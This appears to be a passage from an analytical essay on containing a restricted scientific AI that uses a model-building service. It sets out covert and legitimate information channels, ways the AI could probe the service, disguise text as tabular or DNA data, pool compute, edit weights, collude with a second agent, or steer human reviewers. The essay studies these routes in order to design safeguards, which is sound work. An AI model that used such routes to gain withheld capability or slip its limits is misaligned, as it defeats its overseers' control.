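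Lampson sorted the leaks into three groups. *Storage channels* are files and other records that the service writes and the service's owner can later read. *Legitimate channels* are outputs the service is supposed to produce, such as the bill. The owner has to see the bill, so a dishonest program could encode private data in the amount. Lampson wrote that restricting the bill's form would limit this leak to "a few bits or tens of bits", but eliminating it is much harder. *Covert channels* are not meant to carry information at all. For example, one program can slow down or speed up the computer, and another can read the changes as a signal.

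In the restricted AI's case, information flows the other way, from the service to the customer. Lampson noted that a service may need protection from a prying customer but set that problem aside. His three groups of channels still apply here. The storage channels are logs and temporary model files that the service leaves where the AI can find them. The legitimate channel is the service's reply. One covert channel is the time the reply takes, because a service that needs twenty seconds for one table and three hours for another has probably used different kinds of model.

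Lecture slides from Purdue University summarise a 1975 response by Steven Lipner, who concluded that a system can close the storage and legitimate channels with little overhead, but closing the covert ones slows it down unreasonably. For a model-building service, the legitimate channel is the hard one to close. The timing of replies reveals little, and an operator can hide most of that information by sending every reply on the hour.

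Lampson's remedy for legitimate channels was *masking*, or having the customer determine everything that goes into them. For example, a bill can't carry a message if the customer can work it out in advance from published prices. Predictions can't usefully be masked, because an AI that could work them out for itself would not need the service. The operator has to settle for the less demanding remedy that Lampson suggested for covert channels, which is to accept some leakage and limit its size.

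### How much a reply can carry

If a reply can take $m$ different forms, then $N$ replies carry at most

$$N\log_2 m\ \text{bits}.$$

This holds even if the AI chooses each request after studying the earlier replies. If the service tries 64 model families and names the best one, each reply carries at most $\log_2 64=6$ bits. 10,000 replies therefore carry at most 60,000 bits, or 7,500 bytes, which is the size of a plain text file of about 1,250 English words.

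The real figure would be lower because some winners are predictable. If one family wins 90% of the time and the other 63 split the remaining wins equally, a reply carries about 1.1 bits of information on average.

Other kinds of reply are much larger:

| Reply | Size of one reply |
|---|---|
| name of the winning family | 6 bits |
| a validation score to three decimals | about 10 bits |
| ranking of all 64 families | 296 bits, or 37 bytes |
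| training curve with 1,000 points | about 1,250 bytes |
| predictions for 200,000 compounds | about 250,000 bytes |
| a network with 10 million 32-bit weights | 40 megabytes |

One returned network could therefore carry over 5,000 times as much as 10,000 winners' names.

The limit applies to the amount of information that gets through, regardless of its value. The ranking is entirely about machine learning, while the predictions, which take up about 7,000 times as much space, are mostly about solubility. Most of the 40 megabytes would reflect the AI's own measurements and the random numbers that training started from, so an AI that wanted to learn about network design would learn more from the few hundred bytes that list the layers.

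A short message can also hold the result of a very long calculation. DARTS chose among roughly $10^{18}$ networks. Naming any one of them takes 60 bits, so ten six-bit replies could in principle convey the result of a search that took four days on a GPU. The 7,500-byte limit still rules out transferring something as large as a library of research code, but it leaves plenty of room for a page of good advice.

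### Experiments with chosen datasets

A stronger worry is that the AI chooses the data. If it can send any table, it can run experiments on the service, and even a single number in return may tell it the result of a test it designed.

Take the materials scientist's 10,000 band-gap measurements. A restricted AI holds back 1,000 compounds and sends the service training tables of four sizes, all drawn from the other 9,000. Suppose the errors on the same held-back compounds are:

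| Training compounds | Error (eV) | Improvement on the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.900 | |
| 2,000 | 0.783 | 0.117 |
| 4,000 | 0.700 | 0.083 |
| 8,000 | 0.641 | 0.059 |

Each doubling of the data brings about 0.71 times the improvement of the one before, and 0.71 is $1/\sqrt2$. The errors fit

$$E(n)=0.50+0.40\sqrt{\frac{1000}{n}},$$

so the AI can predict an error of 0.55 with 64,000 compounds, and it can see that no amount of data will bring the error below 0.50 with these descriptors and this service. It has drawn a *learning curve* from four scores, which together carry about 40 bits.

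This is useful science because it shows whether more measurements are worth paying for, but it is also machine learning research. If the AI finds the same pattern in twenty other datasets, it has a general law about how models improve with data. If the request also includes a time limit, 16 calls, one for each combination of four table sizes and four time limits, would show how to divide a budget between data and computation. The rules for how much text a language model needs are results of this kind, and a filter would try to remove them.

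The AI can also make up its own tables. Suppose it sends one column of numbers from 0 to 100, with the answer equal to the number itself, and asks for predictions at closely spaced points up to 150. If the predictions rise in small steps and stay flat above 100, the model is probably dividing the range into pieces and returning an average for each, roughly as a decision tree does. The AI would not know the term "decision tree", but physicists routinely infer what is inside a sealed box this way, and the AI's physics education would include many examples.

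Hiding the service's scores doesn't prevent any of this. In the band-gap experiment, the AI had the true values for the 1,000 held-back compounds, so it could have calculated every error from the service's predictions.

However, experiments on a fixed pipeline can teach the AI only how the available models behave, not how to write or train them. An AI that worked out the idea of a decision tree could probably program one, but it would still be far from able to build a large language model. It would learn even less about training from a prior-fitted network such as TabPFN, because that kind of model doesn't train on the caller's table. Most of what the AI learned would be general judgement that a good scientist already has in part, and little of it would help an engineer whose training run keeps crashing on a thousand chips.

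Building negative controls and half-data tests into the service would be better than trying to detect and ban experiments. Operators could look for made-up tables, or for batches of requests that differ in one respect, but the tests that protect a user from a misleading score look the same. A ban would therefore weaken premise 3 to protect premise 4. With the tests built in, the service could draw the learning curve itself and tell the AI only whether twice as many measurements would reduce the error by more than a tenth.

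### Reading in place of remembering

How much such fragments of information help depends on whether an AI can use information about a subject it never learned. The best evidence comes from the *Deep Ignorance* experiments by EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, with the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. The researchers trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. They removed documents related to biological weapons from some models' training data and left one model's data intact.

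Their strictest filter dropped every document that contained at least two terms from a list of about 6,000, which removed 8.4% of the documents in the main training stage. The model card for EleutherAI's *deep-ignorance-unfiltered* lists the resulting scores on questions about the removed subject:

| Test | Unfiltered model | Strictest filter |
|---|---|---|
| multiple choice, four options | 43.0% | 35.4% |
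| the same kind of question, each answer scored separately | 36.3% | 24.4% |
| broad general-knowledge exam | 44.9% | 43.2% |

Guessing gives about 25% on the first two tests, so the filtered model was at chance on the second and somewhat above chance on the first. The unfiltered model was not far above chance either, so there was not much knowledge to remove.

After the researchers trained the filtered models further on 300 million tokens from the kind of papers that had been filtered out, the models still scored below the unfiltered one. Further training on ordinary encyclopedia text restored none of the missing knowledge, although it restored some in models whose knowledge the researchers had only scrambled after training. This is encouraging for a restricted AI, because its developers could update it on new chemistry without undoing the filter.

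The next experiment bears on premise 4. The researchers took 1,000 abstracts of biology papers and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a multiple-choice question about each one. The questions were meant to be answerable by an expert, hard for a non-expert, and trivial for a non-expert who had read the abstract. Each model answered them both from memory ("closed-book") and with the abstract provided ("open-book").

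The filtered models scored close to chance on closed-book questions. On open-book questions they came close to the unfiltered model, though EleutherAI notes that they were still slightly behind, perhaps because the best answers combine memory with reading. So the models could not recall the subject but could use information about it when given it. The paper shows the scores in a bar chart without exact figures.

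The test was easy, because each question was supposed to be trivial for anyone who had read the abstract. It shows that filtering doesn't damage a model's reading comprehension. Getting a network to train with the help of a manual is much harder, since the AI would have to apply the information over many steps and notice when it had misunderstood something. On the other hand, a 6.9-billion-parameter model is tiny by current standards, and a frontier model would presumably do more with less information. The experiment also concerned facts about biology, and it is unclear how far its results apply to machine learning.

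*Circuit breaking* did prevent open-book use. It is extra training that scrambles a network's internal processing whenever it deals with a chosen subject, and models with both filtering and circuit breaking failed the questions even when the prompt contained the answer. It also lowered the strictly filtered model's score on the general-knowledge exam, from 43.2% to 39.5% in its plain form and to 42.1% in a more elaborate form. Machine learning would be a much worse subject for circuit breaking, because a network that breaks down whenever it deals with gradients can't do fluid dynamics, which also uses them.

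EleutherAI also sees an advantage in open-book use. A company could give an AI access to a sensitive database only when a trusted user is asking, so the same model could serve everyone. The operator of a restricted AI could likewise show it one page about a failed model, let it finish the job, and then clear its memory.

Clearing the AI's memory prevents it from learning from the service only if nothing is left behind. Lampson's first condition for confining a program was that it must keep nothing from one call to the next. A scientific AI with a laboratory notebook breaks this condition, but without a notebook it could hardly run a project lasting months. If it writes down what it learns about the service, every later session and every copy that shares the notebook can build on those notes. Notes about the service could go in a separate file that people read and prune, but an AI that wanted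 to keep a lesson could write it as a remark about chemistry.

### Later evidence

No published study appears to have repeated the open-book test with machine learning as the missing subject. The closest parallel involves computer programming. Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford trained a language model called talkie on English text from before 1931, when there were no programming languages. According to Willison (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, the model has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens.

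The makers' announcement, also called *Introducing talkie*, describes a test of several such models on Python programming problems. Each model saw a few randomly chosen Python functions as examples and had 100 tries at each problem. In one problem, a model was given a function that encodes a message by moving every letter five places along the alphabet, and had to write the decoder. It copied the function and changed the plus sign to a minus, which is correct. This is much simpler than writing software, but the model could learn Python only from the examples.

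The AI could also learn from the service's replies during later training, because developers often continue training a model on records of its own work, and those records would contain everything the service had sent. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, found a way to slow this kind of learning. They filtered medical text out of the training data and interrupted ordinary training with steps that adjusted the parameters to make the model worse at predicting medical text. A 1-billion-parameter model trained this way needed over 20 times as many tokens of medical papers to catch up with an unfiltered model as a model trained only with the filter did. The method also did less damage to the rest of the model's knowledge in larger models.

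But an AI may need less help as it becomes more capable in general. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) reports the effect of removing 97% of the text about astronomy, the Rust programming language and Chinese. In models with 1 billion parameters, this delayed the corresponding skills by 0.62, 0.97 and 0.29 *nats*, the unit of a language model's loss, measured on text about other subjects. The filtered model did catch up with the unfiltered one in astronomy, but only after it had become much better at everything else, typically giving the correct next token nearly twice the probability ($e^{0.62}\approx1.9$).

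This is compatible with the result that filtering works better on larger models. The filtered models in Rathi and Radford's experiment got better at medical text as they grew, but more slowly than the unfiltered ones, so they fell further behind. A restricted AI could likewise be far worse at machine learning than an unrestricted AI of the same size and still know enough to make good use of a hint.

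A direct test would be affordable for small models. *NanoKnow* (2026) sorts questions by whether the answer appears in the training text of a family of small language models, so researchers can compare how the models do on each group with and without a helpful passage. To test premise 4, the passages would be a service's manuals, rankings and error messages, and the models would have to improve a training run, not just answer questions about the manual.

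### Four interfaces

An operator mostly controls this channel by deciding what the reply contains. Four designs cover the range, and each adds something to the one above it:

| Reply contains | Scientific use kept | ML knowledge revealed |
|---|---|---|
| predictions only | screening compounds, filling gaps in data | what the AI can infer from its own experiments |
| predictions with error estimates | also choosing which compounds to measure, and knowing when to distrust a result | slightly more, since the AI could estimate much of this itself |
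| also a ranking of the models tried | very little more | which kinds of model suit which data, a little with every call |
| also the full model and logs | also inspecting the model, running it elsewhere and repairing it | the design, the training procedure, and common faults with their cures |

The second design looks like the best choice for most work, since hiding the error estimates would protect little. Of the four, the third helps the AI's work least relative to how much ML it could teach. Learning that family 17 beat family 32 is of little use in chemistry to an AI without ML knowledge, but over thousands of calls the AI can learn about models from such results.

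If an operator wanted to return rankings, it could replace the model names with labels that change at every call. The AI could then see how close the models' scores were without learning that the same model family keeps performing best on the same kind of data.

The fourth is sometimes what a scientist wants most. Someone who has trained a network to predict which mutations damage a protein may care less about the predictions than about why the network makes them. But the service can answer many such questions about the chemistry or biology without handing over the network. It can report which descriptors affected the prediction and by how much, and predict what would happen if one of them changed.

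### Reasons for a failure

The strongest reply to all this hiding is that science needs some of what the operator hides. When a model fails, the explanation is often in the log, and an AI that sees only "request failed" will waste weeks on the wrong remedy. An experienced operator could translate common failures into scientific terms:

| What an engineer would see | Message for the AI |
|---|---|
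| the loss becomes infinite because one column has huge values | column 12 is a million times larger than the others; check its units |
| good scores on a random split, poor ones on new families | predictions are unreliable for families not in the table; measure a few members |
| tree models return the same value for all the most soluble compounds | no measured compound is this soluble; treat these predictions as lower bounds |
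| no model on the menu beats the average | the descriptors may not determine the answer, or the service may lack a suitable model; ask an engineer |

People would have to write these messages in advance, because a general language model that explained the logs would be as risky here as the language-model agents in ToolUniverse. With 32 fixed messages, each reply would give at most 5 bits of diagnostic information, most of it about the data.

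The last message in the table loses useful information in translation. In the fluid-flow problem, an AI that could see the network's design might notice that its convolutions were too narrow and ask for wider ones. With the translated message, it can only describe the problem to an engineer and wait. Nobody has measured how often this would happen. It would probably be rare in routine screening and common in the new kinds of problem where people most want the AI's help.

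Other scientists also need the hidden details to check a published result. The service could store the full model and log where the AI can't open them and give it a reference number to cite, and a person could write the paper's methods section. The operator would then have to read the journal's replies before the AI does, because a referee may well suggest a machine learning method such as gradient boosting.

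## Whether the service can be used to build a more capable AI

Premise 5 is that using the tools does not let the AI build a more capable AI. This premise can be false even if the operator hides everything except the predictions, because an AI that can order training runs does not need to understand them. How much the AI could do with that access depends on what the service accepts, how much it computes and what it returns.

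### Limits on data, model size and output

Every general-purpose AI system so far has been made in roughly the same way, by training a very large network on a very large and varied collection of text. To produce one, a service would have to accept that kind of data, train a network of that size, pay for the computation and let the caller use the result freely, and the service's operator can limit each of these.

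A caller can turn any text into a table, even for a service that accepts only tables, by putting 100 consecutive characters in 100 columns and the next character in the column to predict. There are fewer than 100 English letters, digits and punctuation marks, so TabPFN-3's limit of 160 possible answers would not prevent this. A limit on rows is a bigger obstacle, because a million rows hold about a million characters, or 170,000 words, the length of one long novel. In *Same Fix, Different Weights*, Kundu (2026) trained three toy models to predict text one character at a time, and each needed about 164 million characters.

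The AI could also disguise text as something the service expects. Three letters of DNA have 64 combinations, enough to encode the alphabet and the digits, and a service that trains models on DNA would also train them on text encoded this way. Comparing every sequence with known genomes would catch this, but it would also flag the artificial sequences that biologists design. It would be safer if the AI never sent data. Instead, laboratory instruments would write to a database, and the service would fetch the measurements the AI named. The AI could then train models on its own simulations only if an approved program had run them.

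A limit on model size is easier to enforce. A network with 10 million parameters is large enough to predict band gaps but far too small for a general AI system. It is also too small for some scientific models, such as protein language models, but people can train the few large models that a field needs and add them to the library.

Returning only predictions matters most if a model does slip through, because the AI can then use the model only by calling the service, and the operator can slow the calls down or switch the service off. Screening 200,000 compounds takes one call, because the predictions don't depend on each other. But writing text with the disguised table model takes one call per character, because each character depends on the one before. If each reply takes a minute, a paragraph of 1,000 characters takes about 17 hours.

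None of this helps if the AI has other computers. A scientific AI would probably run its own programs, including simulations that need many GPUs, and could in principle train a network on the same machines. Only its ignorance of machine learning would prevent that, so premise 5 would depend on premise 1. The operator could reduce this dependence by allowing only approved simulation programs on the large machines and keeping the AI's own code on a small one.

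### The compute limit

Suppose that the service gives each request four hours on one GPU that performs $10^{15}$ operations a second. The total is

$$4\times3600\times10^{15}\approx1.4\times10^{19}\ \text{operations}.$$

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computation behind AI models, estimates that OpenAI used about $2\times10^{25}$ operations to train GPT-4, which it released in 2023. That is about 1.4 million times as much.

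A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, and that a well-balanced run uses about 20 tokens per parameter. A network with $N$ parameters therefore needs about $120N^2$ operations, so one four-hour request could train a network of about 350 million parameters on 7 billion tokens. That size is within the range of Rathi and Radford's filtered models, which were too weak to show dangerous abilities.

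Developers can now match GPT-4's ability with less computation, so the real margin is smaller than 1.4 million. But an AI that can do original research would already be much more capable than GPT-4, and its successor would have to be better still.

The bigger weakness is that a limit on each request does not limit the total:

| Four-hour requests per day | Operations in a year | Share of the GPT-4 estimate | GPUs in constant use |
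|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $5.3\times10^{23}$ | 2.6% | 17 |
| 1,000 | $5.3\times10^{24}$ | 26% | 167 |
| 10,000 | $5.3\times10^{25}$ | 260% | 1,667 |

An AI could easily send 10,000 requests a day, but the service would need 1,667 GPUs to run them, so the simplest limit on how many it runs is the number of GPUs the operator connects.

Many small runs are also less useful than one large run unless each can build on the last. If the service lets the caller continue training an earlier model, a million short runs are equivalent to one long one, so the limit per request doesn't limit the total training. If every run starts afresh, the AI can still average the results, but each additional model helps less. With solubility models like the two whose average had an error of 0.63, the error can't fall below $0.70\times\sqrt{0.6}\approx0.54$, however many models the AI averages.

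A better way to chain the runs needs only predictions. The AI fits a model, subtracts its predictions from the measurements, and asks for a second model of what is left over. Physicists routinely study leftovers this way, and gradient boosting works on the same principle. The chain can become quite accurate on a table of measurements, but it would be far too slow for a language model because every prediction would need a call to every model in the chain.

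### Small additions to an existing AI

The restricted AI is already capable, so it may need only a small addition to become more capable, not a successor built from scratch. Suppose it solves a certain kind of problem in 30% of its attempts. If it makes ten independent attempts, the chance that at least one is correct is $1-0.7^{10}\approx97\%$, but it doesn't know which. It therefore makes a table of 5,000 past answers that experiments have since confirmed or refuted, recording details such as how long each calculation was and whether two methods agreed. It then uses the service to train a model on this table to predict which answers are right. If the model picks a correct answer in three quarters of the cases where there is one, the success rate rises from 30% to about 73%.

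This takes minutes of computing and breaks none of the limits on data type, model size, compute or output. It is also ordinary scientific practice, since scientists want to know which of their calculations to trust, and a rule against it would deprive the AI of a useful check. The gain is limited because the AI gets better only at problems it could sometimes solve already, and picking again from the same ten answers adds nothing. The danger would grow if its developers later trained the AI on the answers it had picked, because the improvement would become permanent and the next round would start from a higher level.

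If the operator had left a general language model in the library, adapting it would add much more capability for little more effort.

### Editing weights without a training run

In November 2026, several research groups reported that language models can change a neural network's weights without a training run. If that worked well on large systems, a limit on training would protect much less. A group at MIT led by Rikiya Takehi reported the first results. They gave GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, the weights of a language model with 0.8 billion parameters. The small model tended to repeat itself until it reached its length limit. Astra could test its changes on a limited number of practice problems. It edited 0.016% of the weights, and the small model's score on a test of 500 maths problems rose from 7.9% to 48.1%.

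Kundu replicated this result with Claude Opus 5.5, which found a different edit and raised the score from 6.7% to between 51% and 58%, depending on how much practice it had. About a third of that gain came from an edit equivalent to making the model's word choices more random, which any user can do by changing a setting. Neither the MIT group nor Kundu could improve a second small model, Google's Gemma 3 270M, which rarely repeats itself. The edits seem to have removed a fault that hid an existing skill, rather than adding a new skill.

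The MIT group also had Astra write whole networks from scratch. Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) at the Alan Turing Institute confirmed in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* that Astra can write a network that plays the video game Breakout well. Its networks for reading handwritten digits were right about 50% of the time, compared with 82% for a simple program that compares each image with the average image of each digit, and 97% for a trained network. Goworek and colleagues conclude that the models mostly translate rules they could have written as ordinary code. An AI that can program would therefore gain little from using Astra this way.

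Repairing large networks is harder. *WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) tested AIs on 42 tasks in reading, repairing, writing and compressing networks. When the AIs had to repair a language model, none came close to the fix found by training. They also performed at or below chance at telling impossible edits from difficult ones.

In the experiment closest to self-improvement, a model edited its own weights. Fan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, gave a freely available 27-billion-parameter model its weights, its graded answers to practice math problems, and 20 opportunities to run itself, but blocked every training tool. In eight sessions, the model submitted three edits and withdrew the other five times. The best edit raised its accuracy on 490 new problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. Each session started from the original weights, so the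 gains did not build on one another, and part of the improvement again came from fewer answers running out of space.

Three smaller models from the same family failed. One made no edit, one reverted its edits after they broke it, and one submitted an edit that cut its score from 47.5% to zero. Fan and colleagues conclude that the ability emerges as models get larger, which would count against premise 5, but their evidence is a single success at one size in one model family. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), an article from an automated newsroom, found no independent replication as of 26 November and reports that Fan and colleagues want a person to approve every new version a model makes of itself.

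*Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) argues that models may find edits that improve a score through search rather than understanding. This hardly matters for safety, since the edits are improvements either way, but it affects whether a restricted AI could do the same. Fazl Barez, an AI researcher at Oxford, told the Hindustan Times that the models' abilities probably emerged only because they had trained on earlier experiments by people. If he is right, withholding ML knowledge would remove most of the skill. The operator should also keep the AI's own weights, and those of any general model, on machines that neither the AI nor the service can read, which is a stronger protection because an AI can't edit weights it can't reach.

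### Agents that write the training code

So far the service has been a fixed program, or at most a search through designs its makers chose. Newer AutoML tools are increasingly language-model agents that write and run the training code themselves. Du, Al Ghiffari and colleagues (2026), in *BioDyad*, contrast the older tools, which adjust models within a search space that people defined, with agents, which search among complete programs.

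In Du and colleagues' system, a language model first inspects the data and writes a plan based on what is known about the biology. It then writes a program, runs a small trial to check that it works, and runs it in full to get a validation score. It records which plan led to which result and uses the record to write the next program. At the end it retrains the best program on all the data. On 76 biomedical prediction tasks, with two hours for each, the system running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 0.738 on a scale from 0 to 1. A single attempt by the same model averaged 0.472. With a weaker model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, single attempts produced a valid result on only 18% of the tasks, but the full system scored 0.701. The main comparison did not include a fixed pipeline such as AutoGluon, so it is unclear how much of this performance a simpler and safer tool could match.

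*AutoScientists* (Gao, Fang and Zitnik, 2026) describes a team of nine agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, three that propose experiments and six that carry them out. They post proposals to a shared forum, criticise each other's ideas before using any computation, and keep a list of dead ends. On BioML-Bench, a set of 24 biomedical tasks with public rankings of human entries, the team ranked above 74.4% of those entries on average, compared with 66.1% for a single agent with the same model and computing budget. This difference is similar in size to the uncertainty in each average, six to seven points. The gap was largest in drug discovery, at 64.5% against 46.2%.

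AutoScientists matters for premise 5 because Gao, Fang and Zitnik also used it to train a small language model. Its team of agents reached a target loss in 34 experiments, and the single agent needed 65. Starting from its own best version, the team found seven more improvements, while the single agent found none in 100 experiments. So a tool that a drug researcher would want can also improve language models. The improvements might not carry over to a large model, but the agents needed no new skill to switch subjects.

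*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026) tested how far such agents can go in AI research, using two then-unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The agents received the central question of each paper, six days and thousands of dollars of computing. The researchers who wrote those two papers then graded the results. The agents had done all the engineering without human help but had made no substantial progress on the questions.

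This is less reassuring than it seems, because the agents had the engineering skill most needed to build a successor, and an AI following a published recipe can largely do without the research judgement they lacked. Two papers are also a very small sample, and the agents' abilities may have improved since July.

### A second AI with the withheld knowledge

If a restricted AI can call an agent like these, it can use the ML knowledge that its developers withheld from it. The restricted AI has the scientific questions and the plans, the agent has the training expertise and the chips, and together they can do what an unrestricted AI could do alone. The restricted AI can also ask for anything in plain language, including a language model. Premise 5 therefore depends on what the agent refuses to do, whereas with a fixed pipeline it depends on what the program is able to do.

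Splitting the work between two AIs still has some value. The agent can start each job with an empty memory and see only one dataset, and it needs no access to the laboratory or the notebook. All communication between the two AIs goes through one channel, which the operator can record. A misaligned restricted AI would have to get its plan past an agent that does not share its history.

The restricted AI might be able to use the service to build a more capable AI. It could describe a collection of computer programs as "reaction records" and ask for a model that predicts the next symbol, and the agent would have to notice the false description. A third AI could check the requests, but it would need ML knowledge to judge them, so it would need safeguards as well. The agent might also have picked up goals of its own in training, or a habit of ignoring limits that get in the way of a good score.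 Bengio and colleagues' worry about collusion between narrow systems applies here, because the two AIs would constantly exchange messages.

The agent therefore needs at least the safeguards of any capable AI that runs code. The limits on its chips and time should be in hardware or in software that it can't change. It should have no internet access and keep nothing between jobs. The restricted AI should fill in a form (which measurements, which quantity to predict, which error matters) instead of writing free text. A fixed program should return the predictions without the agent's comments, which would teach the restricted AI machine learning.

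The protein results in *AutoScientists* suggest a better arrangement. The agents developed a method for predicting how mutations affect the binding of one protein, and Gao, Fang and Zitnik then ran it unchanged on all 217 datasets in a standard collection. The average correlation between predicted and measured rankings rose from 0.657, the previous best, to 0.700. People could similarly have agents develop methods, read the resulting code, and add it to the service as a fixed pipeline. The restricted AI would benefit from the agents' work without sending them requests. It would have to wait when it met a new kind of problem, and somebody would have to understand the code well enough to approve it.

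### Drexler's separation of learning from knowledge

The idea of keeping the ability to learn apart from knowledge of the world is older than any of these tools. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, assumed a difficult situation, in which AI systems can already improve AI systems, nobody can tell what is inside them, and nobody knows how to control an agent more intelligent than people. For that situation, Drexler (2015), in *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, proposed four steps:

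1. Have such a system rewrite itself to be as small as possible while keeping its ability to learn. (MDL stands for minimum description length.) Vocabulary, history and plans take up space and aren't needed for learning, so the smallest version should lack them.
2. Teach copies of this nearly empty learner one subject each, and control exactly what goes in. Drexler calls this knowledge metering.
3. If necessary, shrink each copy again so that it keeps its skill but can no longer learn.
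4. Connect the specialists through narrow interfaces, and return each one to a saved state after every task so that it doesn't accumulate information.

In this scheme, the restricted AI would be a specialist and the model-building service would be the learner, with people deciding what to teach it. TabPFN is already a little like Drexler's learner. It was trained entirely on artificial tables, yet it can find patterns in solubility data without any chemical knowledge.

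But Drexler's learner keeps almost exactly the knowledge that the restricted AI is supposed to lack. He argues that no system can guess the vocabulary of a language it has never met, or facts of chemistry that depend on the mass of the electron. He expects the learner to retain the kind of knowledge found in mathematics, statistics and computer science, because learning depends on it. Machine learning consists largely of those subjects. His argument therefore suggests that metering would work well for facts about people and places and poorly for ML knowledge, apart from practical findings that depend on particular chips and data.

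Drexler also warned that safe components can add up to a risky system. A restricted AI with a model-building service is a simple example, since each may be harmless alone.

His later report, *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), extends the idea from a single system to AI development as a whole. It argues that developers can automate their research with many separate services, such as one that proposes designs and another that tests them, while people decide what to build. AI could then improve quickly without any single agent improving itself. On this view, automating machine learning is fairly safe as long as the services don't belong to an agent with plans of its own.

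One objection is that the 2015 scheme starts from a system capable of recursive improvement, and the point of a restricted AI is to avoid having one. Drexler could answer that he wrote for a world in which somebody has already built such a system. A more practical objection is that developers have not kept the ability to learn separate from broad knowledge. The language model behind AutoScientists does drug discovery in one run and language-model training in the next, and much of its ability to learn new tasks probably comes from the breadth of its training text. Drexler thought that distillation could separate learning ability from knowledge even after the two had developed together, but nobody has shown this for a modern language model.

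The hardest objection to this proposal is that an agent with access to every development service can, in effect, improve itself. In Drexler's 2019 account, people prevent this by choosing what to build. The corresponding rule for the restricted AI is that nothing the service produces may become part of the AI, or of a later version of it, until a person approves it.

### Human experts who build models on request

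The operator could also replace the automated service with machine learning engineers, who would read the AI's request, build the model and send back the predictions. The ML knowledge would stay with people, and no second AI would need safeguards.

Unlike a fixed pipeline, an engineer can ask what the model is for and refuse if she sees that the "reaction records" look like computer code. She can also fix a badly framed request, for example by pointing out that the new compounds come from a family missing from the table, and invent an operation for a problem like fluid flow when no search space contains one. Her help would therefore support premises 2 and 3 as well as premise 5.

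Having an engineer build the models would be slow. An engineer who needs two working days per model builds about 110 a year, and an AI could send that many requests in a minute. Most of those requests probably wouldn't need an engineer, since Ellington and colleagues' simple models came close to the published methods on most tasks, although an AI with full ML knowledge wrote those models.

People also make mistakes when judging requests. An engineer who has approved 99 harmless requests will read the hundredth less carefully, and an AI that understands people well might learn which explanations satisfy her. Kumar and Garrabrant's proposal would help with the second problem, since an AI that knows little about people should be worse at finding such explanations. If a science-only AI had also read a great deal of psychology, it would be riskier to have human experts handle its requests than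 a machine.

The more immediate problem is that an engineer in 2026 has little reason to write the code herself. The agents in the July evaluation did all the engineering without help, so she would probably give the request to one of them and check the result. The human service would then be an agent service with a human intermediary. That is still better than letting the restricted AI talk to the agent directly, because she decides whether the request makes sense and rewrites it in her own words, which removes any hidden instructions.

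A mixed service would use her time best. The fixed pipeline would handle routine requests, and she would step in once for each new kind of problem, as with the narrow search spaces. If one request in 200 involves a new kind of problem, an AI that sends 10,000 requests a year would give her 50 jobs, or about 100 working days. Nobody has measured that share, and it could be many times higher in a laboratory that works on new questions.
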